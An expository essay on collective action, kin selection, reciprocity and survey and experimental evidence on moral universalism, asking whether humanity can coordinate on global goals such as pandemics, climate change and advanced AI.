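# Can humanity coordinate on global goals? Self-interest, family loyalty and what an agreement on AI would require

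## The question and the basic ideas of collective action

Global coordination means that many countries act together towards an outcome that none can secure alone, such as preventing pandemics, limiting climate change or managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is difficult because most people care first for themselves, their families and their friends, while the goals concern everybody. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether people are capable of it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 about how self-interested people could keep the peace, and David Hume wrote in 1739 about how neighbours could drain a shared meadow. Since the 1960s social scientists have studied the same problem under the name of collective action.

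### The sceptical argument

The case for pessimism is that people act mainly for themselves and their families, but global goals require sacrifices for strangers and later generations, so humanity cannot coordinate on such goals.

The philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) gave a well-known version of this argument in *Unfit for the future*. They argued that humans lived for most of their history in groups of no more than about 150, and that our moral feelings evolved to suit life in such groups. People sympathise with a few individuals who are near or similar to them, discount the distant future, and feel little guilt for a harm that millions cause together. These traits make people poorly suited to dealing with climate change. The damage from today's emissions will mostly come late in the century and mostly in poor countries, so drastic action now would not benefit the people who pay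 for it or their children. Politicians who proposed tough measures would probably lose the next election.

Savulescu and Persson did not take the third step. They denied that biology dooms humanity and called for moral education, together with research into drugs or genetic changes that might widen people's concern. This remedy is drastic, but it fits their view that the fault lies in people's motives.

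Other writers put more weight on evolution. The book and essay series *The Darwinian Trap* traces arms races, including AI development, to natural selection, which favours immediate survival and reproduction over long-term global outcomes. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*, propose that human evolution has favoured larger groups that exploit their environment more heavily. This hypothesis supports scepticism about global coordination less than it seems to, because groups grew from bands into nations by getting strangers to cooperate, and Waring and colleagues look for a remedy in global cultural traits, including legal and technical systems.

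As it stands the three-step argument is not valid. It needs two further premises, and both are open to doubt.

People can produce a result that is good for everyone without caring about everyone. In a passage quoted in Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*, Hume describes learning to do another person a service "without bearing him any real kindness", in the expectation of a service in return. Taxation is a larger example. The economist Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, pointed out that no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism and a common culture. States still maintain armies and courts, with money that many of their citizens would rather have kept. But self-interest does not guarantee a shared result either. Econlib quotes the economist Avinash Dixit, who considered Olson's subject arguably the most important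 class of failures of Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the process by which private gain serves the public. Whether narrow motives yield a shared result seems to depend on the arrangements around them, whereas the sceptic needs to show that they prevent one under any arrangements.

The other unspoken premise is that a family's interest diverges from the global interest. For climate change this may be largely true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, nations persist through time, so all of them end up worse off if none cuts emissions. Among living individuals, however, those who are old and rich pass most of the harm to the younger and the future poor, so climate change is not even a problem in which everyone loses by failing to cooperate; "it is worse than that". A pandemic, by contrast, can reach any household within months, and a disaster with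 advanced AI might do the same. A parent who cares for nobody outside the family still has good reason to want both prevented.

The members of a group can all want the same thing, for entirely selfish reasons, and still fail to get it.

### Public goods and free-riding

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it. By Olson's definition, a good is public if nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest of the group once some members have it. Clean air and national defence meet this definition, but a theatre performance does not, because the theatre can turn away people without tickets. Whether something is a public good also depends on which group is considered. Olson observed that a military expenditure may be a public good to one country and a "public bad" to its neighbour, so a goal that unites a nation is not necessarily a goal for the world.

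Free-riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. The temptation is strong when a group member's benefit depends mostly on what others give, contributing costs the member more than it returns, and one member's choice hardly affects anybody else's. Each member can then reason, "If the others provide the good, I will have it anyway. If they don't, my contribution won't bring it about. Either way, I do better to keep my money." Social scientists call a situation a collective action problem when each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed.

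Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act to further their common interests unless somebody coerces them or offers them a separate private reward, even if they all agree on the goal and the means. This surprised many of his colleagues, who had assumed that groups pursue their common interests much as individuals pursue their own. Olson did not think members would keep paying out of fear that others would follow them in quitting, because in a large organisation the loss of one subscriber does not noticeably raise the burden on any other. Small groups do better, though they usually provide less of the shared good than would be best for them.

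### The prisoner's dilemma: a want of incentives

Game theorists show the temptation to free-ride in a small table of payoffs. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied this game, now called the prisoner's dilemma, at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. In the payoffs below, which Skyrms uses, the first number in each pair is yours and the second is the other player's.

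| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting gives you more either way, so two rational players end with 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help them, because a player who felt certain that the other would cooperate would still gain by defecting.

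The same problem can arise among all the world's countries. Suppose that each of 100 countries can pay 10 to give every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Each payment then creates total benefits of 100, but a country that pays alone receives only 1 and loses 9. If all 100 pay, each receives 100 and gains 90. If 99 pay and one holds out, the holdout gains 99. Whatever the others do, a country is 9 better off not paying, but if no country pays, none gains anything. A partial agreement has the same problem. If eleven countries pay, they gain 1 each while the 89 outsiders gain 11 each, and any of the eleven would be 9 better off leaving.

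Every country in this example prefers universal payment to universal refusal, so nobody has to make a net sacrifice for strangers. But the countries have no incentive to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding distinguishes ways to supply one. A Hobbesian solution changes the outcomes. A reliable fine of more than 9 for not paying would make payment the selfish choice, though monitoring and punishment consume resources. States can fine their citizens, but no world government exists to fine states. A "Socratic" solution, such as Savulescu and Persson's proposal, changes what the players want. In this example, a country would break even by paying alone if it valued a benefit to each of the other 99 at one eleventh of a benefit to itself, and any higher value would make paying worthwhile. That is a great deal of concern for foreigners, but far less than impartiality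 would require.

### The assurance game: a want of trust

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if and only if the other does. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story by Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) and Skyrms give the game the same payoffs.

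| Assurance game | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Nobody gains here by betraying a partner who cooperates, since 4 beats 3. The risk is cooperating alone, which yields 0. Hunting stag is the better bet only if you think the chance that your partner will do the same is above three in four. A hunter who thinks the odds are even will hunt hare, although both hunters would prefer the stag. Even with the right incentives, the hunters may lack what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust".

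The example of the 100 countries becomes an assurance game if the benefit of 100 arrives only when every country pays, as when a single leak would ruin the whole effort. Free-riding is pointless, because a country that holds out gets nothing. But each country must be confident that all 99 others will pay. If it gives each of them an independent 95 per cent chance of paying, the chance that all pay is about 0.6 per cent, and paying is a very bad bet. Paying is worth the risk only if the chance for each country is above roughly 97.7 per cent.

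Hume's example of draining a meadow shows how group size can change the kind of strategic problem people face, as well as their chances of cooperating. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain it because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Skyrms reads the passage as a stag hunt, which is clearly right for two neighbours. A thousand people would fail, according to Hume, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a design and because each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". The second reason is free-riding, which more trust would not solve.

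The difference is easy to miss because both problems can be illustrated with herdsmen on a common pasture. Savulescu and Persson use the herdsmen to illustrate climate change, and in their version, an assurance game, it is rational for a herdsman to hold back only if he can trust enough of the others to do the same. In the usual version, a herdsman keeps the whole profit from an extra cow and shares the damage with everybody, so he still gains by adding one when he trusts his neighbours to hold back. Reassurance would therefore save the pasture only in Savulescu and Persson's version.

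Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Skyrms supposes that two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma above, with a 60 per cent chance of a further round after each one. A player may always defect, or may cooperate until the other defects and never again after that. Two players who follow the second, retaliating strategy can expect 3 a round for an average of two and a half rounds, or 7.5. A defector who meets a retaliator gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 7, which is less than cooperating would have brought. Two constant defectors can expect 5 each, and a retaliator who meets a defector can expect 4. These are the payoffs of an assurance game. Players now have a reason to cooperate, but only if each thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the other is a retaliator. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future dealings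 turns the problem of cooperation from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without solving it. In the standard models he reviews, a population of hare hunters tends to go on hunting hare.

### Who has to coordinate

The parties to a global agreement may be individuals, companies or states, and what is true of one kind may not be true of another. States are few enough to watch one another, which billions of individuals can hardly do. Companies in a competitive market also face a free-rider problem. Olson noted that all the firms in an industry would like a higher price, but each keeps raising its output because a firm that held back alone would sell less and the price would fall anyway.

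The sceptical argument infers the conduct of states directly from the motives of individuals. Olson warned against treating a group's behaviour as the sum of its members' interests. He argued that in a democracy a small, tightly organised minority tends to prevail over a larger but looser majority. He added that states often have "interests and ambitions apart from those of" their citizens. A population may therefore not get a treaty it wants, and a government may join one that few of its citizens have thought about.

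A government, too, is made up of many players. The political scientist Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, suggested calling the state "they" instead of "it". He described international negotiation as a game on two boards. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts on one and with parties, ministries and interest groups on the other, and any agreement must be acceptable on both.

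Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already favoured, for domestic reasons, the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not have carried it without the foreign pressure. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately wanted the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". The governments could change course without any change in what their citizens wanted.

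The two boards also explain a kind of failure that neither payoff table covers, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A government intends to keep its promise but cannot get it approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress declined to ratify the change. Fear of this can prevent an agreement even between governments that trust each other's intentions.

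### Why AI raises the question

Four terms recur in discussions of AI as a global problem. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. Transformative AI would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every field. As of December 2026, frontier systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but methods for controlling them remain imperfect. Many people think this calls for joint action, because a dangerous system could cause harm across borders and a company or state that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* argues that even if engineers made each AI system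 reliable, developers and nations rationally pursuing their own interests could still bring about a result that none of them wants.

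## Why people favour kin and friends

The sceptical argument starts from a premise few people dispute, that most of us care more for our children, siblings and friends than for strangers. Evolutionary biologists have explained how natural selection could produce such preferences. Their explanations also bear on how large a group can be and still cooperate through affection, memory and gossip alone.

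### Kin selection

In biology, an altruistic act lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's. Natural selection ought to remove such behaviour, because animals that accept help and give none leave more offspring. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, explained how altruism towards relatives can evolve. Relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene, so a gene that leads its bearer to help them can spread even though the bearer has fewer offspring as a result.

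Hamilton's rule, in the form that Frank (2013) gives, says that altruistic behaviour increases when rB − C > 0. C is the cost to the actor and B is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in expected offspring, and r is the relatedness between them. Hamilton measured r as the expected fraction of the recipient's genes that are copies of the actor's, inherited from a common ancestor. If an act costs the actor one expected child and brings the recipient three, it meets the condition when r is greater than 1/3.

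| Recipient | r | rB − C | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | +0.5 | More than 2 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | −0.625 | More than 8 |
| Stranger | 0 | −1 | None is enough |

A gene for doing this favour would spread if the favour went to siblings, but not if it went to cousins. Hamilton wrote that in the world of the model, nobody would die for any single person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers or eight first cousins. Nobody would die to save strangers, even a thousand of them. The model also implies a good deal of selfishness within the family, since siblings take from one another whenever they can use at least half of what they take.

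Field studies support the prediction that animals help close relatives most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* reports that some birds help relatives raise their young far more often than they help unrelated pairs, and that Japanese macaques defend mainly close kin. Humans also generally do more for close kin than for others.

Kinship matters here because it makes altruists more likely to help other altruists. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two altruists get 11 offspring each and two selfish organisms get 5 each. When the types are mixed, the selfish organism gets 20 and the altruist gets none. If pairs form at random, the selfish type always does better. If the two types are equally common, altruists do better once more than about 77 per cent of organisms have a partner of their own type. Living among relatives is the most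 important source of such matching in nature, but any other source would have the same effect.

### Reciprocity and reputation

Friends usually share no recent ancestor, so kin selection does not explain why people help them. Trivers (1971) proposed in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient is likely to return the favour. The two must meet repeatedly, recognise each other and be able to refuse help to a cheat. Vampire bats seem to meet these conditions. A bat dies if it goes more than a couple of days without food. One that has fed will often regurgitate blood for a hungry companion, especially a companion that has recently done the same for it. This is not altruism in the biological sense, because the helper gains more than it loses over its lifetime.

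Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, write the condition for helping in the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the responsiveness of others in place of relatedness. Helping is worthwhile if the benefit given, multiplied by the degree to which others respond in kind, exceeds the cost. They argue that responsiveness falls quickly as a group grows, partly because memory is limited. In an experiment they describe, people who had to remember whether each of 15 partners had cooperated last time were wrong 24 per cent of the time, roughly the error rate expected if they had forgotten half the partners and guessed.

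Cooperation is harder still in a shared project, because a member who withholds a contribution to punish one cheat also punishes everyone else. Among rules of the type "help if enough others helped last time", the only stable one in randomly formed groups is to help only if every other member did, so a single lapse ends the cooperation. The rule also has trouble getting started, because it works only in a group where everyone already follows it. If one person in ten follows it, only about one in 100,000 random groups of five will consist entirely of followers.

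Reputation can extend cooperation to people who have never met. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Richard Alexander with extending direct reciprocity in this way. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, so a helper can be repaid by a third party. In a simple model that Powers and Lehmann review, helpers who refuse to help known cheats can persist only if the chance of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds what the helper loses divided by what the recipient gains. If the recipient gains four times what the helper loses, helpers must know their partner's reputation more than a quarter of the time.

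Knowing how others have behaved becomes difficult even in fairly small groups. In simulations where ten randomly chosen members observed each act, helping was stable in groups of 20 and very rare in groups of 100. A new partner has about a one-in-two chance of having seen your last act in the smaller group, but only about a one-in-ten chance in the larger. Gossip can partly make up for this. In experiments, it conveyed reputations well among about ten people, and several reports were more accurate than one. But in a large group the news has to pass through more people, any of whom may misremember or lie.

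These figures are rough, since remembering a partner's last move differs from knowing a friend, and the simulated groups would have done better with more witnesses. Still, they suggest that kinship sustains sacrifice within a family, direct reciprocity sustains cooperation among perhaps a dozen or two people, and word of mouth may sustain it among several dozen. Even the groups of 150 in which Savulescu and Persson say our moral feelings evolved are larger than that. Powers and Lehmann conclude that large-scale human cooperation depends on institutions, which can set rules and punish those who break them. Repeated dealings may be more effective among states, because there are few of them and they keep written records.

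### Parochial altruism

People also risk their lives for groups much larger than a family, most obviously in war. Parochial altruism is generosity towards one's own group, often joined with hostility to outsiders. Both the generosity and the hostility are puzzling, because generous people make sacrifices that benefit others and hostile people give up trade and alliances with their neighbours.

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) uses a computer simulation to test whether altruism and parochialism could have evolved together. Each simulated person is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, shared by the whole group. In a group of 26, the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Tolerant people gain from peaceful contact with tolerant members of other groups,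 but parochial people do not. People who are both selfish and tolerant therefore leave the most offspring within any group.

War can reverse this. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a model that starts with 20 groups of selfish, tolerant people and lets mutation introduce the other types. In each generation, every group meets another. A meeting is more likely to turn hostile the more parochial people there are on either side, but only parochial altruists fight. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other are fighters. One in five hostile meetings then leads to war. The stronger side wins 60 per cent of these wars, and the rest end in a draw. Whether the war is won or drawn, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, half of the remaining losers also die, and the winners'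 children fill the empty places.

Over 50,000 generations the population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. In the peaceful state, 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists, 24 per cent of meetings were hostile, and most people were selfish and tolerant. Arrow, in a *Science* commentary that Bownds (2007) quotes, calls the two dominant types "generous warriors" and "selfish traders". Tolerant altruists, who might seem best suited to a global project, were the rarest type in both states.

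A fighter in the simulation would have left more descendants by becoming any other type. Fighting spread anyway because evenly matched groups avoided war. Most wars were between a group with many fighters and one with fewer, so the spoils went mainly to other fighters. War matched altruists with altruists, as common ancestry does in kin selection.

In the warlike state, about 3.6 per cent of the population died in war in each generation. That rate is plausible, since it is less than a third of the figure that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence on early humans. When groups were larger or more people migrated between them, the groups became more alike, which reduced both war deaths and the share of parochial altruists.

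A simulation can show that a history is possible, but not that it happened. Choi and Bowles say they have no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They point to an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group, and punished outsiders more heavily than insiders for being ungenerous to that group. If the model is roughly right, it supports part of the sceptic's case, since some of our readiness to sacrifice for others may have evolved as readiness to fight. But the model's peaceful state fits that case less well, because groups in it mostly got along, to their mutual benefit, even though hardly anyone was an altruist.

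### Group selection and the limits of evolutionary explanation

Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Biologists call this group selection, and they have argued about it ever since. In the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded most biologists that it was weak. A selfish mutant in a group of altruists leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so selfishness should spread through the group long before competition between groups can stop it. Supporters revived the idea in the 1990s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the new version is mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most cases, if not all.

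The dispute resumed when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) attacked kin selection theory itself in *The evolution of eusociality*. According to National Geographic's *Inclusive Fitness*, they called it mathematically flawed and basically superfluous, and the first published reply had 137 signatories. In that reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, Abbot, Abe and colleagues accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence, but the three did not change their position.

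The debate between kin selection and group selection matters little for global coordination. Both require the benefits of altruism to go disproportionately to other altruists, so neither gives any reason to expect that evolution made people equally generous to everybody.

But this doesn't rule out people coming to care about everybody. When biologists speak of a gene for altruism, they mean one that makes altruistic behaviour somewhat more likely, so upbringing and culture can still matter a great deal. They also define altruism by its effect on reproduction, whatever the motive. A mother who runs into a burning house is thinking about her child, and Hamilton's rule at most explains why she loves the child so much.

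Evolved feelings also respond to cues, so they can extend well beyond those they evolved for. Birds feed whatever hatches in their nest, which cuckoos exploit by laying their eggs there. Adoptive parents love children who are not genetically related to them. Hostility to outsiders seems to be flexible too. Choi and Bowles write that there is "ample evidence" that teaching, accidental exposure and other parts of socialisation can redirect or even override parochialism.

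This objection refutes the claim that biology makes it impossible to care about strangers. It does not show how much most people do care about them, which has to be measured.

### What people report as their main motives

*Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence on how family ranks among people's social motives. It analysed questionnaires from 7,296 people in 27 countries, who rated statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me". In every country, people rated caring for kin and keeping a partner above finding a new partner. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 standard deviations large, and the average gap between caring for family and seeking a mate was 1.62. For caring for one's own children, which only parents rated, it was 1.67.

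The figure for family was originally 1.54. Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021) recalculated it in a *Corrigendum* after finding coding errors in the data from Spain. The correction slightly widened the gap and did not change their conclusions.

The people in the 27-country sample were young, with an average age of 24. Young people care more than older people about finding a partner, but they still put caring for family ahead of it. Caring for family led by 1.52 standard deviations among American undergraduates with an average age of 19, and by 1.03 among single people across several samples. The ranking depends on the question, though. In a study Ko and colleagues describe, which asked what people would do to realise their full potential, status came first and family care no longer stood out.

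Pick, Ko and colleagues later published a larger dataset on the same motives, with 15,915 people in 42 countries. They collected it in two waves, from 2016 to 2019 and during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Participants were again young, with average ages of about 24 and 29. The first wave probably overlaps with the 27-country sample, so the two datasets should not count as independent confirmation.

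These studies compared family care with motives such as safety, avoiding disease, friendship, status and finding a mate. None of the motives concerned strangers, future generations or the world as a whole, so the studies do not show whether people put their families before humanity. Participants also did not have to choose between motives, so a father who gave caring for his children the highest rating might have rated preventing pandemics just as highly.

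## How far moral concern reaches beyond the family

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether strangers deserve the same concern as relatives. Economists have recently begun to measure how much concern people show for strangers.

### Impartial care and family feeling

The Chinese philosopher Mozi, who lived in the fifth century BC, blamed partiality for most of the harm in the world. A ruler who cares only for his own state attacks other states, he argued, and a man who cares only for his own family robs other families. Mozi and his followers, the Mohists, wanted people to care for everybody impartially. Some people found this unrealistic, and Mozi replied with a thought experiment. A man leaving for war must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends, one who cares for everybody alike and one who cares only for his own. Mozi thought that anyone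 would choose the impartial friend, even someone who scoffed at impartial care.

The example proves less than Mozi wanted, because the soldier wants somebody else to be impartial but can still favour his own family, much as a free-rider wants others to contribute.

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, said that caring for everybody equally amounted to denying one's father. The Mohist Yi Zhi held that care has no degrees, although people first practise it on their parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that people love a neighbour's baby as much as a brother's. But Mencius also wanted concern to extend beyond the family. He thought anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and he advised a king to honour the old people in his own family and then do the same for the old people in other families.

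In the second century AD, the Stoic philosopher Hierocles pictured each person inside a series of circles that ran from close family to all of humanity, and urged people to draw the outer circles inwards. Hume thought that people had only a "confined generosity" and that rules of justice arose partly to make up for it.

### Putting a number on concern

Universalism means giving strangers the same weight as members of one's own group. People are universalist to different degrees, which economists measure by asking them to divide money between somebody close to them and a stranger. They cannot keep any of the money themselves, so their answers depend mainly on how they weigh the two recipients.

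Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, turn such a split into a number. They suppose that a person attaches a weight to each recipient's welfare and makes the weighted total as large as possible. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the money received, so that each extra dollar does less good than the one before, the best division follows a simple rule:

Share given to the in-group member = weight on the in-group member ÷ (weight on the in-group member + weight on the stranger)

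Suppose you give a friend's welfare a weight of 3 and a stranger's a weight of 1. You would then divide $1,000 by giving your friend 3 ÷ (3 + 1) of it, or $750, and the stranger $250. At that split, another dollar would do the stranger three times as much good, but you care three times as much about your friend, so you have no reason to move money either way.

The exact weights depend on the assumption that the value of money is logarithmic. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of the amount a person already had, the same split would mean you gave your friend nine times the stranger's weight. People who share more with strangers count as more universalist under either assumption, but the ratios are only rough.

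The split also doesn't measure how much a person cares in total. Someone who would make great sacrifices for friends and strangers alike would divide the money equally, and so would someone who barely cared about either.

### The Global Universalism Survey

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden used these questions in the Global Universalism Survey, which the polling company Gallup carried out between September 2020 and February 2021. The survey covered about 64,000 people in 60 countries that hold 85 per cent of the world's population. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable local sum, and had to give it all to two other people with the same standard of living.

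Each person answered three questions. In two, one recipient was a random stranger from the same country and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or somebody who shared the respondent's religion or ethnic background. In the third, respondents chose between a random person from their own country and a random person from anywhere in the world.

Half of the answers were equal splits, and 15 per cent gave everything to the closer person. The table applies the rule above to some of the results.

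| Closer person / more distant person | Implied ratio of weights | Who divided the money this way |
|---|---|---|
| $500 / $500 | 1 | 26 per cent of respondents, every time |
| $540 / $460 | 1.2 | Ethiopians, on average |
| $630 / $370 | 1.7 | All respondents, on average |
| $740 / $260 | 2.8 | People in China, India and Israel, on average |
| $1,000 / $0 | No upper limit | 6 per cent of respondents, every time |

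People favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. On average they gave 22 per cent more to a relative than to somebody who only shared their religion. Across countries, strangers got an average of 38.1 per cent of the money when they competed with relatives, friends and the other closer groups. Nationality mattered a good deal too, as foreigners got an average of 37.5 per cent when they competed with a compatriot the respondent had never met.

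Most people therefore behave more as Mencius expected than as Mozi hoped. They favour those close to them but still leave a good deal for strangers. The average split gives a foreigner about 0.6 of a compatriot's weight. In the earlier example of 100 countries, it was enough to value foreigners at one eleventh of oneself. The survey can't show whether people meet that threshold, because it compares foreigners with compatriots and not with the respondents themselves.

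### What people think is right

To test whether people favour their families while believing that they ought not to, the interviewers asked half the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The closer person's average share was 63.4 per cent in the ordinary version and only 0.6 percentage points lower in the moral one. Telling some respondents that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference.

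VoxEU's *Moral universalism*, a summary by the same economists, concludes that most of the variation in people's behaviour reflects disagreement about what is right. People may instead have called their own preferences right, which would also explain why their answers barely changed. Either way, most people do not seem to see their partiality as a failing, so an appeal to conscience may not change it much.

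### Problems with the measure

In 11 per cent of the decisions, people gave more to the stranger than to the closer person. Many of these answers look like mistakes. Among people who gave strangers up to half the money, those who gave more were more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have done so, as we would expect if many respondents or interviewers had swapped the two recipients.

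Cappelen and colleagues therefore reversed the "flipped" answers of 4,328 people, or 6.8 per cent of the sample. In the most common case, the person had apparently given strangers everything. These changes lower the measured level of universalism, but the study's main findings hold without them, except for one of its results on democracy.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, raise other objections, mainly to an earlier American survey that told people to assume both recipients had the same income. The global survey's wording, "the same standard of living", answers some of these objections, but two still apply. First, somebody who lives like an ordinary American would rank near the top of society in Uganda, so respondents may give foreigners less because they picture them as well-off by local standards. Second, a random stranger may belong to the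 respondent's own group. About 70 per cent of Americans are Christian, so a Christian who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American is probably dividing it between two Christians.

If people picture foreigners as privileged, they would look less universalist than they are, though the overlap between groups would have the opposite effect. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne leave open whether better wording would change the results.

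### Kinship, democracy and trust

People in richer countries are, if anything, slightly less universalist. The correlation between national income and universalism is −0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. How equally people treat compatriots and foreigners is almost unrelated to national income.

Family structure is a better predictor of universalism. Among countries of similar income, those with historically tighter extended families and higher rates of cousin marriage tend to be less universalist (correlations of −0.42 and −0.44). One explanation is that loyalty to relatives benefited people who worked and traded mainly with kin. Societies that historically relied on irrigation, which requires close cooperation between neighbours, are also less universalist. These correlations do not establish causation, and without the adjustment for income, the link with historical family tightness is weak enough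 to be due to chance.

Cappelen and colleagues looked more closely at whether democracy widens concern. Countries became democratic at different times, so the researchers could compare age groups that had spent different shares of their lives under democracy. A lifetime under full democracy was associated with giving strangers about 4 percentage points more than a lifetime under none. This result loses its statistical significance when the flipped answers are left as they were.

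In a second test, of 2,741 migrants, those from more democratic countries distinguished less between their own groups and other people in their new country. They did not differ significantly from other migrants in how they treated foreigners. Democracy may therefore help groups within a nation get along without doing much to increase concern for the rest of the world.

More universalist countries also have a smaller gap between people's trust in those they know and their trust in strangers, foreigners and followers of other religions. Among countries of similar income, the correlation between universalism and this gap is −0.64. Greater trust in outsiders could help in an assurance game, although people may trust foreigners and still distrust foreign governments.

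### Games for real money

Nobody in the survey had to give up anything. Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran a more demanding test, described in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, with adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each player received ten tokens, worth the local equivalent of 50 cents each, and divided them among envelopes marked "Personal", "Local" and "World".

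Players kept their Personal tokens. The experimenters doubled each Local token and shared it equally among four people from the player's area, including the player. They tripled each World token and shared it equally among twelve people, the same four plus eight from other countries. A World token returned a quarter of a token to the player and gave the other eleven people a total of 2.75 tokens. A player who valued everybody else's gains at 30 per cent of their own would have done best to put all ten tokens in the World envelope.

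*Globalization and human cooperation* (Buchan and colleagues, 2009) found that people gave more to World relative to Local if their country was more globalised, and also if their own lives were. This is the opposite of what we would expect if globalisation made people rally to their own ethnic or language group. The result is encouraging, but six countries are a small sample, and people who already care about the wider world may seek out more contact with it.

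Concern for the world need not weaken local loyalties. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, found that people who identified with all of humanity pursued local and national goals as strongly as global ones. The British prime minister Theresa May had implied otherwise in 2016, when she said that people who think of themselves as citizens of the world are citizens of nowhere. But according to Cappelen and colleagues, Americans who divide money more equally in universalism questions do donate less to local organisations and more to national and international ones.

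In a larger experiment, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with compatriots, foreigners and partners of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree across the nations, whether their choices were private or public. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* reports that the difference was significant in 39 of the 42 nations. Its own experiments, in the United States and five Asian societies, found that people with a stronger "global consciousness" distinguished less between their own group and outsiders.

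Countries differed widely in the survey, but in the prisoner's dilemma players favoured their compatriots to a similar degree everywhere. Part of the reason may be that Romano and colleagues recruited people online, and internet users in different countries may be more alike than the countries' general populations are. The game also measures something different, since a player may cooperate with a compatriot either out of greater concern or because they expect cooperation in return. Even in the survey, a respondent's country explains only about 8 per cent of the variation, so most of the differences are between people in the same country.

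How much people contribute globally also depends on their other options. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* describes an online experiment with 1,401 people. Players cooperated less globally when they could also cooperate locally, but larger rewards for global cooperation offset the drop. These shifts may have happened without any change in the players' concern for others.

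### Has the circle expanded?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that altruism began among relatives and neighbours, and that reasoning has widened moral concern over history. He reasoned that people who defend their conduct in public have to give reasons that others can accept, and "they belong to my group" will not persuade an outsider. In a passage that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Singer wrote that "we are beginning to recognize that our obligations extend to all human beings".

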